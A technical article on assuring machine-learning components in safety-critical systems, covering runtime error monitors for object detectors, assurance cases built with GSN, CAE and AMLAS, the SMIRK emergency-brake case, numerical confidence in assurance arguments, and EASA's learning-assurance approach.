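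The monitors, which Dario and colleagues describe as complementary, together caught about half the errors. They rejected 41% of the images to do so, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The unfamiliar-input monitor was hardly better than chance on these images, but it did much better on images that the team had deliberately spoiled. With strong noise, for example, the network failed on 82% of images, and the monitor caught every failure. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore useful against a broken camera or unexpected weather, but does little about errors on ordinary images.

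Monitors trained on a detector's actual misses do better than monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict whether a detector has missed a person, using the detector's internal values and a second, general-purpose vision network. When the monitor had a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs raised the share found from 64.3% to only about 65%. In rain, snow and fog, the new monitor helped less, raising the share from 66.1% to 71.4%.

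In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for an object detector that uses laser scans of street traffic. The monitor examines the detector's internal values over several successive scans and looks for missed objects in the corridor ahead of the car. When set to catch 95% of the scans with a miss, it also flagged 75.9% of those without one. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance as a warning, ranking a scan with a miss as more suspicious than one without only 44% of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because scans with misses tend to contain more objects, and therefore have a higher top confidence score.

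Other monitors estimate whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes such monitors for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The proof that the vehicle avoids obstacles depends on assumptions, for example that it responds to steering as its designers' model predicts and that its detector misses no obstacle. A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and a logical formula combines the estimates. Some assumptions matter only at certain times. When the vehicle has detected no obstacle, it may have missed one, but false detections are irrelevant. (The paper's formula swaps the conditions for missed and false detections, so a monitor built from it would ignore missed obstacles exactly when they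 matter.) The probabilities cannot simply be multiplied, because one cause, such as murky water, can break several assumptions at once. This is a position paper with no experimental results.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an estimator for an aircraft that taxis by camera. It calculates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the runway's centreline, taking into account whether the image is unfamiliar. When the inputs differ from the data used to build the model, the estimator treats nine possible ranges of position as equally likely. Seven of these lie within 2 m, so the estimator gives a 78% probability of being on course even when it has no information about the aircraft's position. Anyone who sets an alarm threshold needs to know this. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal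 Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies a similar network of probabilities to automated valet parking, and uses a hazard analysis to choose which environmental conditions to include.

### The detector and its fallback together

With a monitor, the dangerous event is no longer every miss but a miss without a warning. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, define their safety target this way for a system that recognises stop signs. If the monitor catches a share c of the misses early enough for the vehicle to stop, the remaining failure probability is

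p(remaining) = p(miss) · (1 − c)

A yard detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 has ten times the miss rate the owner allows. If a monitor catches 95% of the misses, 5 failures remain per 100,000 encounters (0.001 × 0.05), which is half the permitted rate. The fallback can also fail. If the vehicle does not stop in time after 2% of the correct alarms, the failure rate rises to 6.9 per 100,000.

Kläs and colleagues count every use of the system outside its domain as a failure, because nobody can test such use representatively. They add the chance of such use to the failure rate measured in tests. In their example, the target is 2 failures in 1,000. A 0.05% chance of being outside the domain accounts for 0.5 in 1,000, which leaves about 1.5 in 1,000 for the errors that tests can measure.

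The calculation is only as reliable as the evidence for the 95% catch rate. Under the failure-free formula, the monitor must catch 59 out of 59 real misses to show a catch rate of 95% at 95% confidence. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 needs about 59,000 encounters to produce that many misses, which would take the fleet of fifty vehicles two months. The monitor would need a true catch rate of about 99.6% to have an 80% chance of passing this test.

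It is better to test the detector and monitor as one system and count only the misses without a warning. Meeting the owner's target of 1 in 10,000 still requires 29,956 encounters without such a failure, but that is about half as many as testing the monitor separately. The developers also avoid multiplying two uncertain estimates. A monitor makes the system safer and more likely to pass the test, but it does not reduce the number of encounters needed to show that the system meets its target.

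Developers could obtain 59 misses much faster by staging difficult encounters or spoiling images, but the result would apply only to misses of that kind. The detector and monitor may also fail on the same inputs. If a smeared lens blinds both in 1 encounter in 10,000, that uses up the owner's allowance, however well the monitor performs otherwise. In Dario and colleagues' results, for example, the monitor that used the network's internal values caught about 20% of errors on ordinary images but under 6% on images with strong noise, because the noise disturbed those values. A monitor with its own sensor, such as a laser scanner, shares fewer causes of failure with the camera.

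### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that always raised the alarm would catch every miss, but the vehicle would never move. Taylor and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule. Let λ be the number of false alarms that the owner would accept to avoid one miss, and p the calibrated probability that a box contains a person. Ignoring the box has an expected cost of λp, and reacting to it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The vehicle should therefore react when

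p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

An owner who would accept 99 unnecessary stops to avoid one miss should have the vehicle stop for any detection box with at least a 1% chance of containing a person. This rule requires accurate scores at the low end, where a calibration error of one percentage point is as large as the threshold. It also applies only where the detector has drawn a box, so it cannot help when the detector has missed the person completely.

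At ten images a second, the 5% false-alarm rate in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment would mean 36,000 false alarms in a 20-hour day. They would come every two seconds if evenly spread, or keep the vehicle stopped for an hour if they all came in a row.

False alarms delay the work less if the fallback is to slow from 2 m/s to 1 m/s rather than to stop. Slowing shortens the braking distance and gives the detector twice as many images per metre. The developers could also make the vehicle respond only after the monitor flags several images in a row, which filters out isolated false alarms but delays the response. Waiting for six images would be too late for the person who steps out 5 m ahead, because the detector must find that person by the fifth.

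## The assurance case for a machine learning component

A run of 29,956 encounters without a recorded miss shows little about the yard vehicle if the encounters were unlike those in the yard, if reviewers overlooked some misses, or if the vehicles in service run different software. Even a sound result covers only the detector and its monitor, not other parts that can fail, such as the brakes. In an assurance case, engineers write down these conditions as claims, attach evidence to each, and explain why the claims together show that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

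### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. In *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), each claim is a *goal*, such as "the vehicle stops for people in its path often enough". A *strategy* below it describes how smaller goals together support it, for example by covering every way a stop can fail. The branches end in *solutions*, which are references to evidence such as a test report. Separate symbols show the *context* (this yard, at up to 2 m/s), the assumptions and the justifications. A diamond marks a goal that still lacks an argument.

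The main argument also relies on things that need their own justification, such as the data. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, marks each of these with an *assurance claim point*, a small square that leads to a separate argument. The six points cover the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results.

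*Claims-arguments-evidence* (CAE) is a simpler notation with stricter rules about the steps in an argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, used it to write argument templates for autonomous systems. They allow five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent claim, making it more precise, calculating a value, and connecting it to evidence. Each step needs a *side claim* that explains why it is valid. For example, engineers might replace "the detector is reliable enough" with "the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000". The side claim is that 1 in 10,000 is low enough for this yard, which testing the detector cannot support.

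### The number in the claim and belief in the claim

The probability in the claim "missed encounters are below 1 in 10,000" describes the detector, while assurance confidence is how strongly the assessor believes the claim. If a second team checks the labels and finds them correct, the assessor may become much surer of the claim, even though the detector misses as many people as before. An assessor can also be almost certain that a poor detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10.

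Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a system that "correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitoria with confidence 60%". The 95% describes the system's performance, and the 60% describes how well the evidence supports that figure. Their templates separate the doubt that a statistical method calculates from doubt about whether the method's assumptions hold. Bloomfield and colleagues regard the rules for combining the two as an open research topic.

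### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the case while developing the component. The University of York process has six stages. Each stage ends with a completed part of the argument in GSN, and engineers return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem.

1. *Scoping.* Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them the ML component must meet. They state these without reference to any ML method. If a laser scanner also looks for people, the camera detector may have less to achieve.
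2. *Safety requirements.* They translate the result into requirements that they can measure on a model, always including performance and robustness. Experts or simulations then check that a model meeting these requirements would make the system safe.
3. *Data.* The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and justifies this. It then produces three separate data sets, for development, internal testing and verification, with a log of how it collected them and a report on whether they meet the specification.
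4. *Model learning.* The developers produce the model, the results of their internal tests and a log that explains their main decisions, such as the choice of network and score threshold.
5. *Verification.* People independent of the developers produce test results or mathematical proofs for every safety requirement. They also keep a log to show that the developers never saw the verification data.
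6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model in the system and test it in realistic scenarios. They record the errors they expect from it and show that the system can detect these errors and respond safely.

The verification data in AMLAS serve a different purpose from the yard's 29,956 encounters. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to collect difficult cases and test the model "to breaking point". This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of failures on such data is not the failure probability in ordinary operation. The yard therefore needs both a set of deliberately difficult encounters and a random sample of real ones.

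AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from the safety process for the whole system, so a team can complete all six stages with a target that is far too lenient.

### A case for the yard vehicle

The owner's limit of 1 in 10,000 covers people whom neither the detector nor the monitor notices in time. The case also needs a limit for the hazard itself, the vehicle failing to stop for a person in its path. Suppose the owner sets this limit at 12 in 100,000 encounters.

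Dong and colleagues divide such a target in two steps. A *hazard and operability study* is a systematic search for ways in which a system can deviate from its intended behaviour. A *fault tree* then traces each hazard back to the failures that could cause it and gives each failure a probability. The yard's fault tree is small:

p(no stop) ≤ p(miss) · (1 − c) + p(brakes)

The detector may miss 100 people in 100,000. The monitor must catch at least 90% of these misses in time, a share called c, which leaves at most 10. The brakes may fail in 2 encounters, which brings the total to at most 12. The calculation does not assume that the failures are independent, because c is the share of actual misses that the monitor catches, and adding the probabilities never understates the chance of at least one failure.

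The split between detector and monitor guides the design, but the developers test the two together, so the statistical result supports a single claim about the pair. If the limit for the brakes also comes from a test at 95% confidence, the total of 12 holds with only 90% confidence, because either test could have passed by luck.

The table sets out the case. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument.

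| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector and monitor together overlook fewer than 1 person in 10,000 | 29,956 encounters with nobody overlooked | Earlier versions may have failed the same test | The assessor's own register of every version tested |
| The test encounters are representative of the yard | Comparison of the test log with shift rosters and gate records | Nobody tested in snow | Winter encounters, or a ban on driving in snow |
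| The labels are correct | Two people's review of every recording | The reviewers saw the detector's boxes and may have overlooked the same people | A new review of a sample without the boxes, checked against a laser scanner |
| The model stayed the same throughout the test | Daily digital fingerprints of the weights, code and thresholds | Someone changed the camera's exposure, which the fingerprint does not cover | A log of camera settings, and new encounters to replace those before the change |
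| Vehicles in service run what the developers tested | A fingerprint check at every start | The production computer is slower and skips images | A replay of recorded encounters on that computer, comparing outputs and timing |
| The brakes fail to stop the vehicle in time in fewer than 2 encounters in 100,000 | About 150,000 stops on a test rig without a failure | The rig did not reproduce a full trailer on wet concrete | Stopping tests in the yard with the heaviest trailer in the wet |

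Dividing the target can also create a gap between the parts. Suppose the detector's testers assume a stopping distance of 4 m and count a person reported at 4.5 m as a success. If the brake engineers test for a stop within 5 m, both teams can prove their claims and the vehicle can still hit the person. The case therefore also needs a claim that both teams used the same stopping distance.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

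In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, and published the software, the data and all 34 items that AMLAS requires. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects objects that do not resemble the training data, and the car brakes if the object passes both checks. The operational domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian, who must be upright.

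The hazard analysis found that SMIRK could miss a pedestrian or brake for something else, which the team calls "ghost braking". The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing about ghost braking, so SMIRK does not brake when it detects an anomaly. The same response would be dangerous in the yard, where there is no driver to take over.

The team simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification. They used 208,884 images, in which the pedestrians were three figures that the developers had not used: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

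| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

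SMIRK met its two other requirements, for position and speed. The largest position error was 12.8 cm against a limit of 50 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process against a limit of 100.

The network met the limit on false positives only with the anomaly detector, which also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Over all distances, 92% of the additional misses were images of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting it, so one mistake can make it reject a pedestrian for the rest of an encounter. SMIRK still braked for the construction worker in all four full-system tests that included him.

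Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it does not meet the one for five-image sequences. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% did, but the test used a limit of 3%.

In the full-system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. Two of the 25 still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the impact. The ML component worked correctly in both collisions, and both tests counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking.

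The percentages have no confidence bounds, and most of the images are near-copies of each other. The pedestrian images used for verification come from 1,848 scenarios, with about 110 images each. Even if these scenarios had been random encounters from real driving, and SMIRK had handled them all, they would show only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 600, at 95% confidence. The 93% limit comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could meet it, but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of collisions.

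The SMIRK team acknowledges other gaps. The network missed 16% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, and the anomaly detector raised this to 22%. The team switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 m because it was unreliable at that range. The simulated road contained almost nothing that a network could mistake for a person, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The team has not analysed how much of the case would apply to a real car, and warns against using SMIRK in one. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

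### Confirmation bias and independent review

People who write an assurance case start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. This invites confirmation bias. A team that expects to pass can easily overlook a limit of 3% when the requirement allows only 1%. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the reasons to doubt a case.

Their main remedy is to make defeaters part of the case. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recording of a worker whom the detector and monitor both missed. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the fact that reviewers could see the detector's boxes. Bloomfield and colleagues list 18 defeaters for an ML component, from faulty test equipment to metrics that fail to measure safety, and suggest a response to each. For the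 difficulty of comparing and combining performance metrics, they suggest only further research. They also propose writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false.

Defeaters offer little protection if the people writing the assurance case choose only those they can answer. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore held workshops at which outside experts looked for more. Picardi and colleagues give the assurance team its own data set of rare and difficult cases, which the developers are not allowed to see until they have finished the model. Hawkins and colleagues ask for verification to be more independent as the model becomes more critical, up to verification by a separate organisation.

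For the yard, someone who does not report to the project manager should write the counter-case and decide when a defeater has been answered. If the developers have no winter encounters by the launch date, the defeater about snow stays open, and the vehicles have to stay parked when it snows.

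## Measuring confidence in the assurance argument

The yard's assessor may be almost certain that the labels are correct, fairly sure that the test encounters were representative, and less sure about the brakes on wet concrete. The owner has to make a single decision and would like to know how confident to be in the argument as a whole.

Standards that require less work where less is at stake also create a need for a numerical measure of confidence. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for level A software and 26 for level D, and wants to measure how much confidence the other 45 would have added. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed on what "fair chance" meant, though they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers trusted risk figures over their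 engineers' doubts.

### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby developed *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and judging assurance cases that extends claims-arguments-evidence. Reviewers must first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that each claim follows from the claims below it, given the side claim. They must also refute every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program-checking tool might be acceptable, but not a hundred. The aim is an *indefeasible* argument, one that no credible new information would overturn. The assessors estimate their confidence in each claim, as a probability that it is true, only after these checks.

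Assessors begin with the evidence and separate what was measured from what it means. In the yard, the measured claim is that the detector and monitor missed nobody in 29,956 encounters. The useful claim is that they miss fewer than 1 person in 10,000. The assessors have to estimate the probability that the useful claim is true given the measured one, which is not the same as the test's 95% confidence level.

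A system that overlooks 1 person in 100,000 is about 15 times as likely to produce a clean result as one exactly at the limit (74% against 5%). Bloomfield and Rushby use the logarithm of such a ratio, one of several *confirmation measures*, to judge how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. If these two systems are the only possibilities, an assessor who thought them equally likely before the test should now be 94% sure of having the better one, but an assessor who gave the better one only a 5% chance should be 44% sure. The starting belief matters as much here as in conservative Bayesian inference.

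Where one claim supports another, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in the upper claim by multiplying the assessor's confidence in the lower claim, in the inference from it and in the side claim. If these are 80%, 95% and 90%, confidence in the upper claim is 68.4%.

### Combining several claims

When several claims support a higher-level claim, the confidence calculation depends on how they support it. Bloomfield and Rushby define a concern as a scenario in which the higher-level claim is false, and treat confidence as the share of concerns that the evidence eliminates.

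Different kinds of evidence can eliminate different concerns. In their example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging code that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in this, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is

0.05 · 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. The side claim is that the two really are diverse and independent. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, multiplying by 0.9 reduces the total to about 89.5%.

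This reduction is too harsh. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when the side claim is weak, but in this example adding the static analysis lowers the assessor's confidence below the 95% that testing alone gave. The multiplication gives both kinds of evidence no weight if they are not independent, although even complete overlap would leave the 95% from testing. Allowing for that gives 0.9 · 99.5% + 0.1 · 95%, or about 99%.

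Dependence matters more when each support is weak. Two independent supports, each with 49% confidence, combine to 74%. If both eliminate the same concerns, the combined confidence stays at 49%, and if they eliminate entirely different ones, it reaches 98%. For two label reviewers who both saw the detector's boxes, the combined confidence is probably near the bottom of this range. An assessor who does not know how far two supports overlap can safely use the larger of the two confidences.

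Other arguments divide the risk into separate parts. Suppose that 60% of it comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the claims about these parts, the total is a weighted average:

0.6 · 90% + 0.3 · 95% + 0.1 · 80% = 90.5%

If the assessor is 99% confident that the division is complete and free of overlaps, this becomes 89.6%.

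When an argument depends on every one of its claims, confidence in the argument is the product of the confidences in the claims, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI developer would take a system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within another five, and shut the system down within one more. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps, confidence in the whole argument is 21.8%.

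Bloomfield and Rushby apply all their rules to the same three confidences, 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three claims support the one above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | Product of 90%, 89% and 95%, the last two assuming that the earlier claims hold | 76.1% |
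| Each covers a separate part of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| All eliminate the same concerns | Largest confidence | 90% |
| They eliminate concerns independently | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

Depending on the rule, the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. Reviewers should therefore check the choice of rule before they argue about whether a confidence should be 85% or 90%.

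### The rules they gave up

Bloomfield and Rushby previously used only the rules in the first two rows, the sum of doubts and the product, for every step. Both rules lower confidence at each level of the argument, so the top claim always scores very low and the argument's shape hardly affects the result. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment with seven components needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

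Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the two rules for general use. They keep the product for cases like the cyberattack example, where it is exact. They also suggest both rules as a supplementary check, because a single weak claim lowers the result sharply and so shows where to investigate.

The yard needs the old rules more than this suggests. All six main claims in its case, from the test result to the brakes, have to hold. If the assessor is 95% sure of each claim, assuming that the others hold, multiplying the six figures gives 73.5% confidence in the whole case. Without that assumption, confidence in the whole is at least 70%, however the claims depend on each other, because the six 5% doubts add up to 30%. Averaging the figures would give 95%, which is far too high because one false claim can break the argument. To be 95% sure of the whole, the assessor would have to be about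 99.1% sure of each claim.

A broken argument does not necessarily mean a dangerous vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that allows for both possibilities:

R = P · R(argument right) + (1 − P) · R(argument wrong)

Here P is confidence in the argument and R is the risk. If the yard's argument is right, the vehicle fails to stop in at most 12 of 100,000 encounters. Suppose the figure is 100 if the argument is wrong. With P at 73.5%, the overall risk is about 35 in 100,000, and three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The figure of 100 is a guess, but on these numbers the owner would gain more from resolving doubts about labels and snow than from a detector that misses fewer people.

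### Bayesian belief networks

Some claims depend on each other in ways that none of these rules can describe. A *Bayesian belief network* (BBN) can represent these dependencies as a graph of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those it influences. Each fact has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the facts that influence it. When an assessor enters a piece of evidence, software recalculates the probabilities of the other facts.

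Bloomfield and Rushby use a BBN to assess how much evidence a passed test provides about a program. The program and the *oracle*, the means of judging whether a test result is correct, both come from the same specification, so an error in the specification can make both wrong. The same could happen in the yard if the labelling instructions wrongly exclude people who are lying down. The detector would learn to ignore them, and the reviewers would not count the misses.

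The inputs include a 99% chance that the specification is correct. The oracle is very likely to be correct if the specification is correct, and almost certain to be faulty otherwise. Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program would pass the test 33% of the time, or 13% if the developers first made sure that the specification was easy to test. These results do not follow from the printed inputs. According to their table, an incorrect program has a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is faulty, which gives 14% and 8%. To produce the published results, that chance would have to be about 86%.

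Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the inputs were "plucked from the air", and say that the relationships between the facts matter more than the values. That is reasonable for exploring an argument, but the discrepancy shows how easily a wrong input can go unnoticed when nobody knows what result to expect. They recommend BBNs only for steps with complicated dependencies. An argument diagram does not record those dependencies, so software cannot derive a useful network from it.

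### Assurance measures for a taxiing aircraft

Asaadi and colleagues apply a Bayesian belief network to the system itself rather than to the assurance argument. Their estimator for a taxiing aircraft calculates an *assurance measure*, the probability that a system has a required property. Here the property is that the aircraft is within 2 m of the runway's centreline. Two of the team, Denney and Pai, had earlier helped develop a method that followed the structure of the argument, but the team now says such methods are hard to validate objectively because they rely on subjective data.

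The network repeats the same variables for each moment. It combines the camera image, a check for unfamiliar images, the perception network's estimates of position and heading, and the aircraft's previous position. It also forecasts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead. In one simulated example, the measure gave about a 95% probability that the aircraft was within 2 m.

Asaadi and colleagues checked the measure against the aircraft's true position, which the simulator records. Under cloud at 12:15, the perception network alone detected 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 m off the centreline. The assurance measure detected 99%, but it also wrongly rejected 20% of acceptable positions. In clear weather at 11:45, the perception network detected 20% of the departures and the measure detected 80%. In three morning tests with a differently trained perception network,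 the measure made no errors.

The team's rule counts the aircraft as off course when the measure gives at least a 30% probability that it is more than 2 m away. But when the model has no useful information, it gives a 78% probability of being on course. The remaining 22% is below the threshold, so the rule counts the aircraft as on course. A threshold of 20% would avoid this but would cause more unnecessary stops.

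### Dempster-Shafer methods and their counterexamples

An assessor with little evidence may not want to divide all belief between "true" and "false". *Dempster-Shafer theory* allows some of it to remain uncommitted. In one application to assurance cases, by Ayoub and colleagues, the assessor divides a total of 1 between "sufficient", "insufficient" and "uncertain" for each item of evidence. A fault tree might get 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and test results 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To combine them, the method multiplies the values, discards contradictory pairs and rescales the rest:

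(0.7 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.5) / (1 − 0.7 · 0.2 − 0.1 · 0.5) = 0.815

The combined evidence is therefore sufficient to a degree of 0.815. Researchers are still developing related methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) carries belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends this kind of assessment to systems in operation.

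In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve methods. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, five used Bayesian belief networks and one used weighted averages. For each method, they looked for cases close to its inventors' own examples in which it gave an implausible answer, and they found such cases for nine of the twelve.

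One counterexample applies the method just described to a system with 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs show that the designers have eliminated 20 of them, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. Then one proof turns out to be worthless because somebody entered the wrong premises into the proving software. Its sufficiency falls to 0.05, but the evidence for the other hazards is good, so the sufficiency of the whole argument falls only from 0.801 to 0.765. The method still accepts the argument, even though there is almost no good evidence for one hazard.

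Graydon and Holloway then merge nineteen of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that sufficiency drops to 0.079. That figure is wrong because they divided by 21 when only three hazards remained. The correct average is 0.555, so the method would still accept the argument, contrary to their conclusion. But they are right that the way engineers count hazards should not change the result this much.

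They also tested a BBN method in which one input was confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Lowering this input from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

### How far the reply succeeds

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from using one calculation to assess both the soundness and the strength of an argument. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would not accept a claim supported only by a worthless proof, so they would have to repair the argument before calculating anything. The completeness of the hazard list would be a side claim, and multiplying by it would reduce 90% confidence to 0.09%.

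They call the hazard-counting example contrived because confidence in each claim should change when engineers divide the evidence differently. A better answer is that their own weights avoid the problem, which comes from weighting every hazard equally. If a hazard with half the total risk is split into ten hazards with a twentieth each, the weighted average stays the same.

The reply is convincing for serious doubts that reviewers have noticed, but less so for moderate ones. Suppose twenty claims cover equal shares of the risk, and the assessor is 95% sure of nineteen and 70% sure of the last. The average is 93.75%, so the weak claim barely lowers it. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 leaves its users to set the threshold for treating a claim as true, so they would have to decide whether 70% is enough. A decision-maker should see the confidence in each claim as well as the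 average, because the individual figures would reveal the weak claim. However, if nobody notices that a proof has wrong premises, it passes the soundness check and keeps its high score.

### Where the numbers come from

Bloomfield and Rushby rely on assessors and subject experts to supply the input numbers, preferably by consensus. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for such numbers in any of the proposals they reviewed, and only two of the twelve methods had been tested empirically.

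In one test, 31 master's students judged simple arguments on a verbal scale. When a student judged the same argument twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much, but the researchers had tuned it on the same data. In the other test, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Neither test compared anyone's confidence with what later happened.

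Barrett and colleagues compared a simulated expert panel's estimates with outcomes, though not for safety claims. They assigned expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, to fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had the copies revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 general forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The panel did worst where its members disagreed most, although this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. An assessor might reasonably treat disagreement among experts as a warning, but success on general forecasting questions is weak evidence that a panel can judge whether a fleet's test encounters were representative.

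Graydon and Holloway propose three checks for any method of measuring confidence. Different assessors should reach similar results for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The last check is the most important. It is also the hardest, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with worked examples, which cannot replace this check.

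Assessors could build a track record sooner by judging smaller claims. For instance, before a second team reviews the yard's labels, the assessor could write down a probability that the team will find no overlooked person. But the high confidences that these arguments need are hard to verify. By the failure-free formula, it takes 427 independent judgements without an error to show with 95% confidence that an assessor who is "99.3% sure" is right at least 99.3% of the time. Few projects will settle that many claims. Until somebody collects such a record across many projects, the yard's owner can use these numbers to decide which doubt to investigate next, but should not treat a total above 95% as grounds for approving the vehicle.

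## Certification in aviation

In aviation, EASA in the European Union and the FAA in the United States set the failure limit and judge the evidence. Both authorities have long approved software based on requirements that engineers can trace to code, but engineers cannot trace requirements this way in a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, call EASA's response top-down because the agency wrote general objectives for ML components before approving any. They call the FAA's response bottom-up because it started with one simple product and agreed with the manufacturer what evidence would be enough.

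### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) sets out what applicants can expect until there are binding rules. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, which extends the development assurance used for ordinary software. EASA defines it as all the planned and systematic actions that show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust. "Confidence" here means assurance confidence, and the definition gives no numerical value for it.

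EASA arranges the work in a *W-shaped process*, two Vs side by side. For example, engineers might be developing a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. On the way down the first V, they derive the network's requirements from those of the aircraft, define the conditions in which it has to work, collect and label images, and plan the training. They train the network at the bottom and verify it on test data on the way up. In the second V, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. The conversion may remove some weights or store them with fewer digits, so a good result from the first V does not automatically apply to the converted network. All parts of the aircraft that involve no learning still follow the ordinary V-model in parallel.

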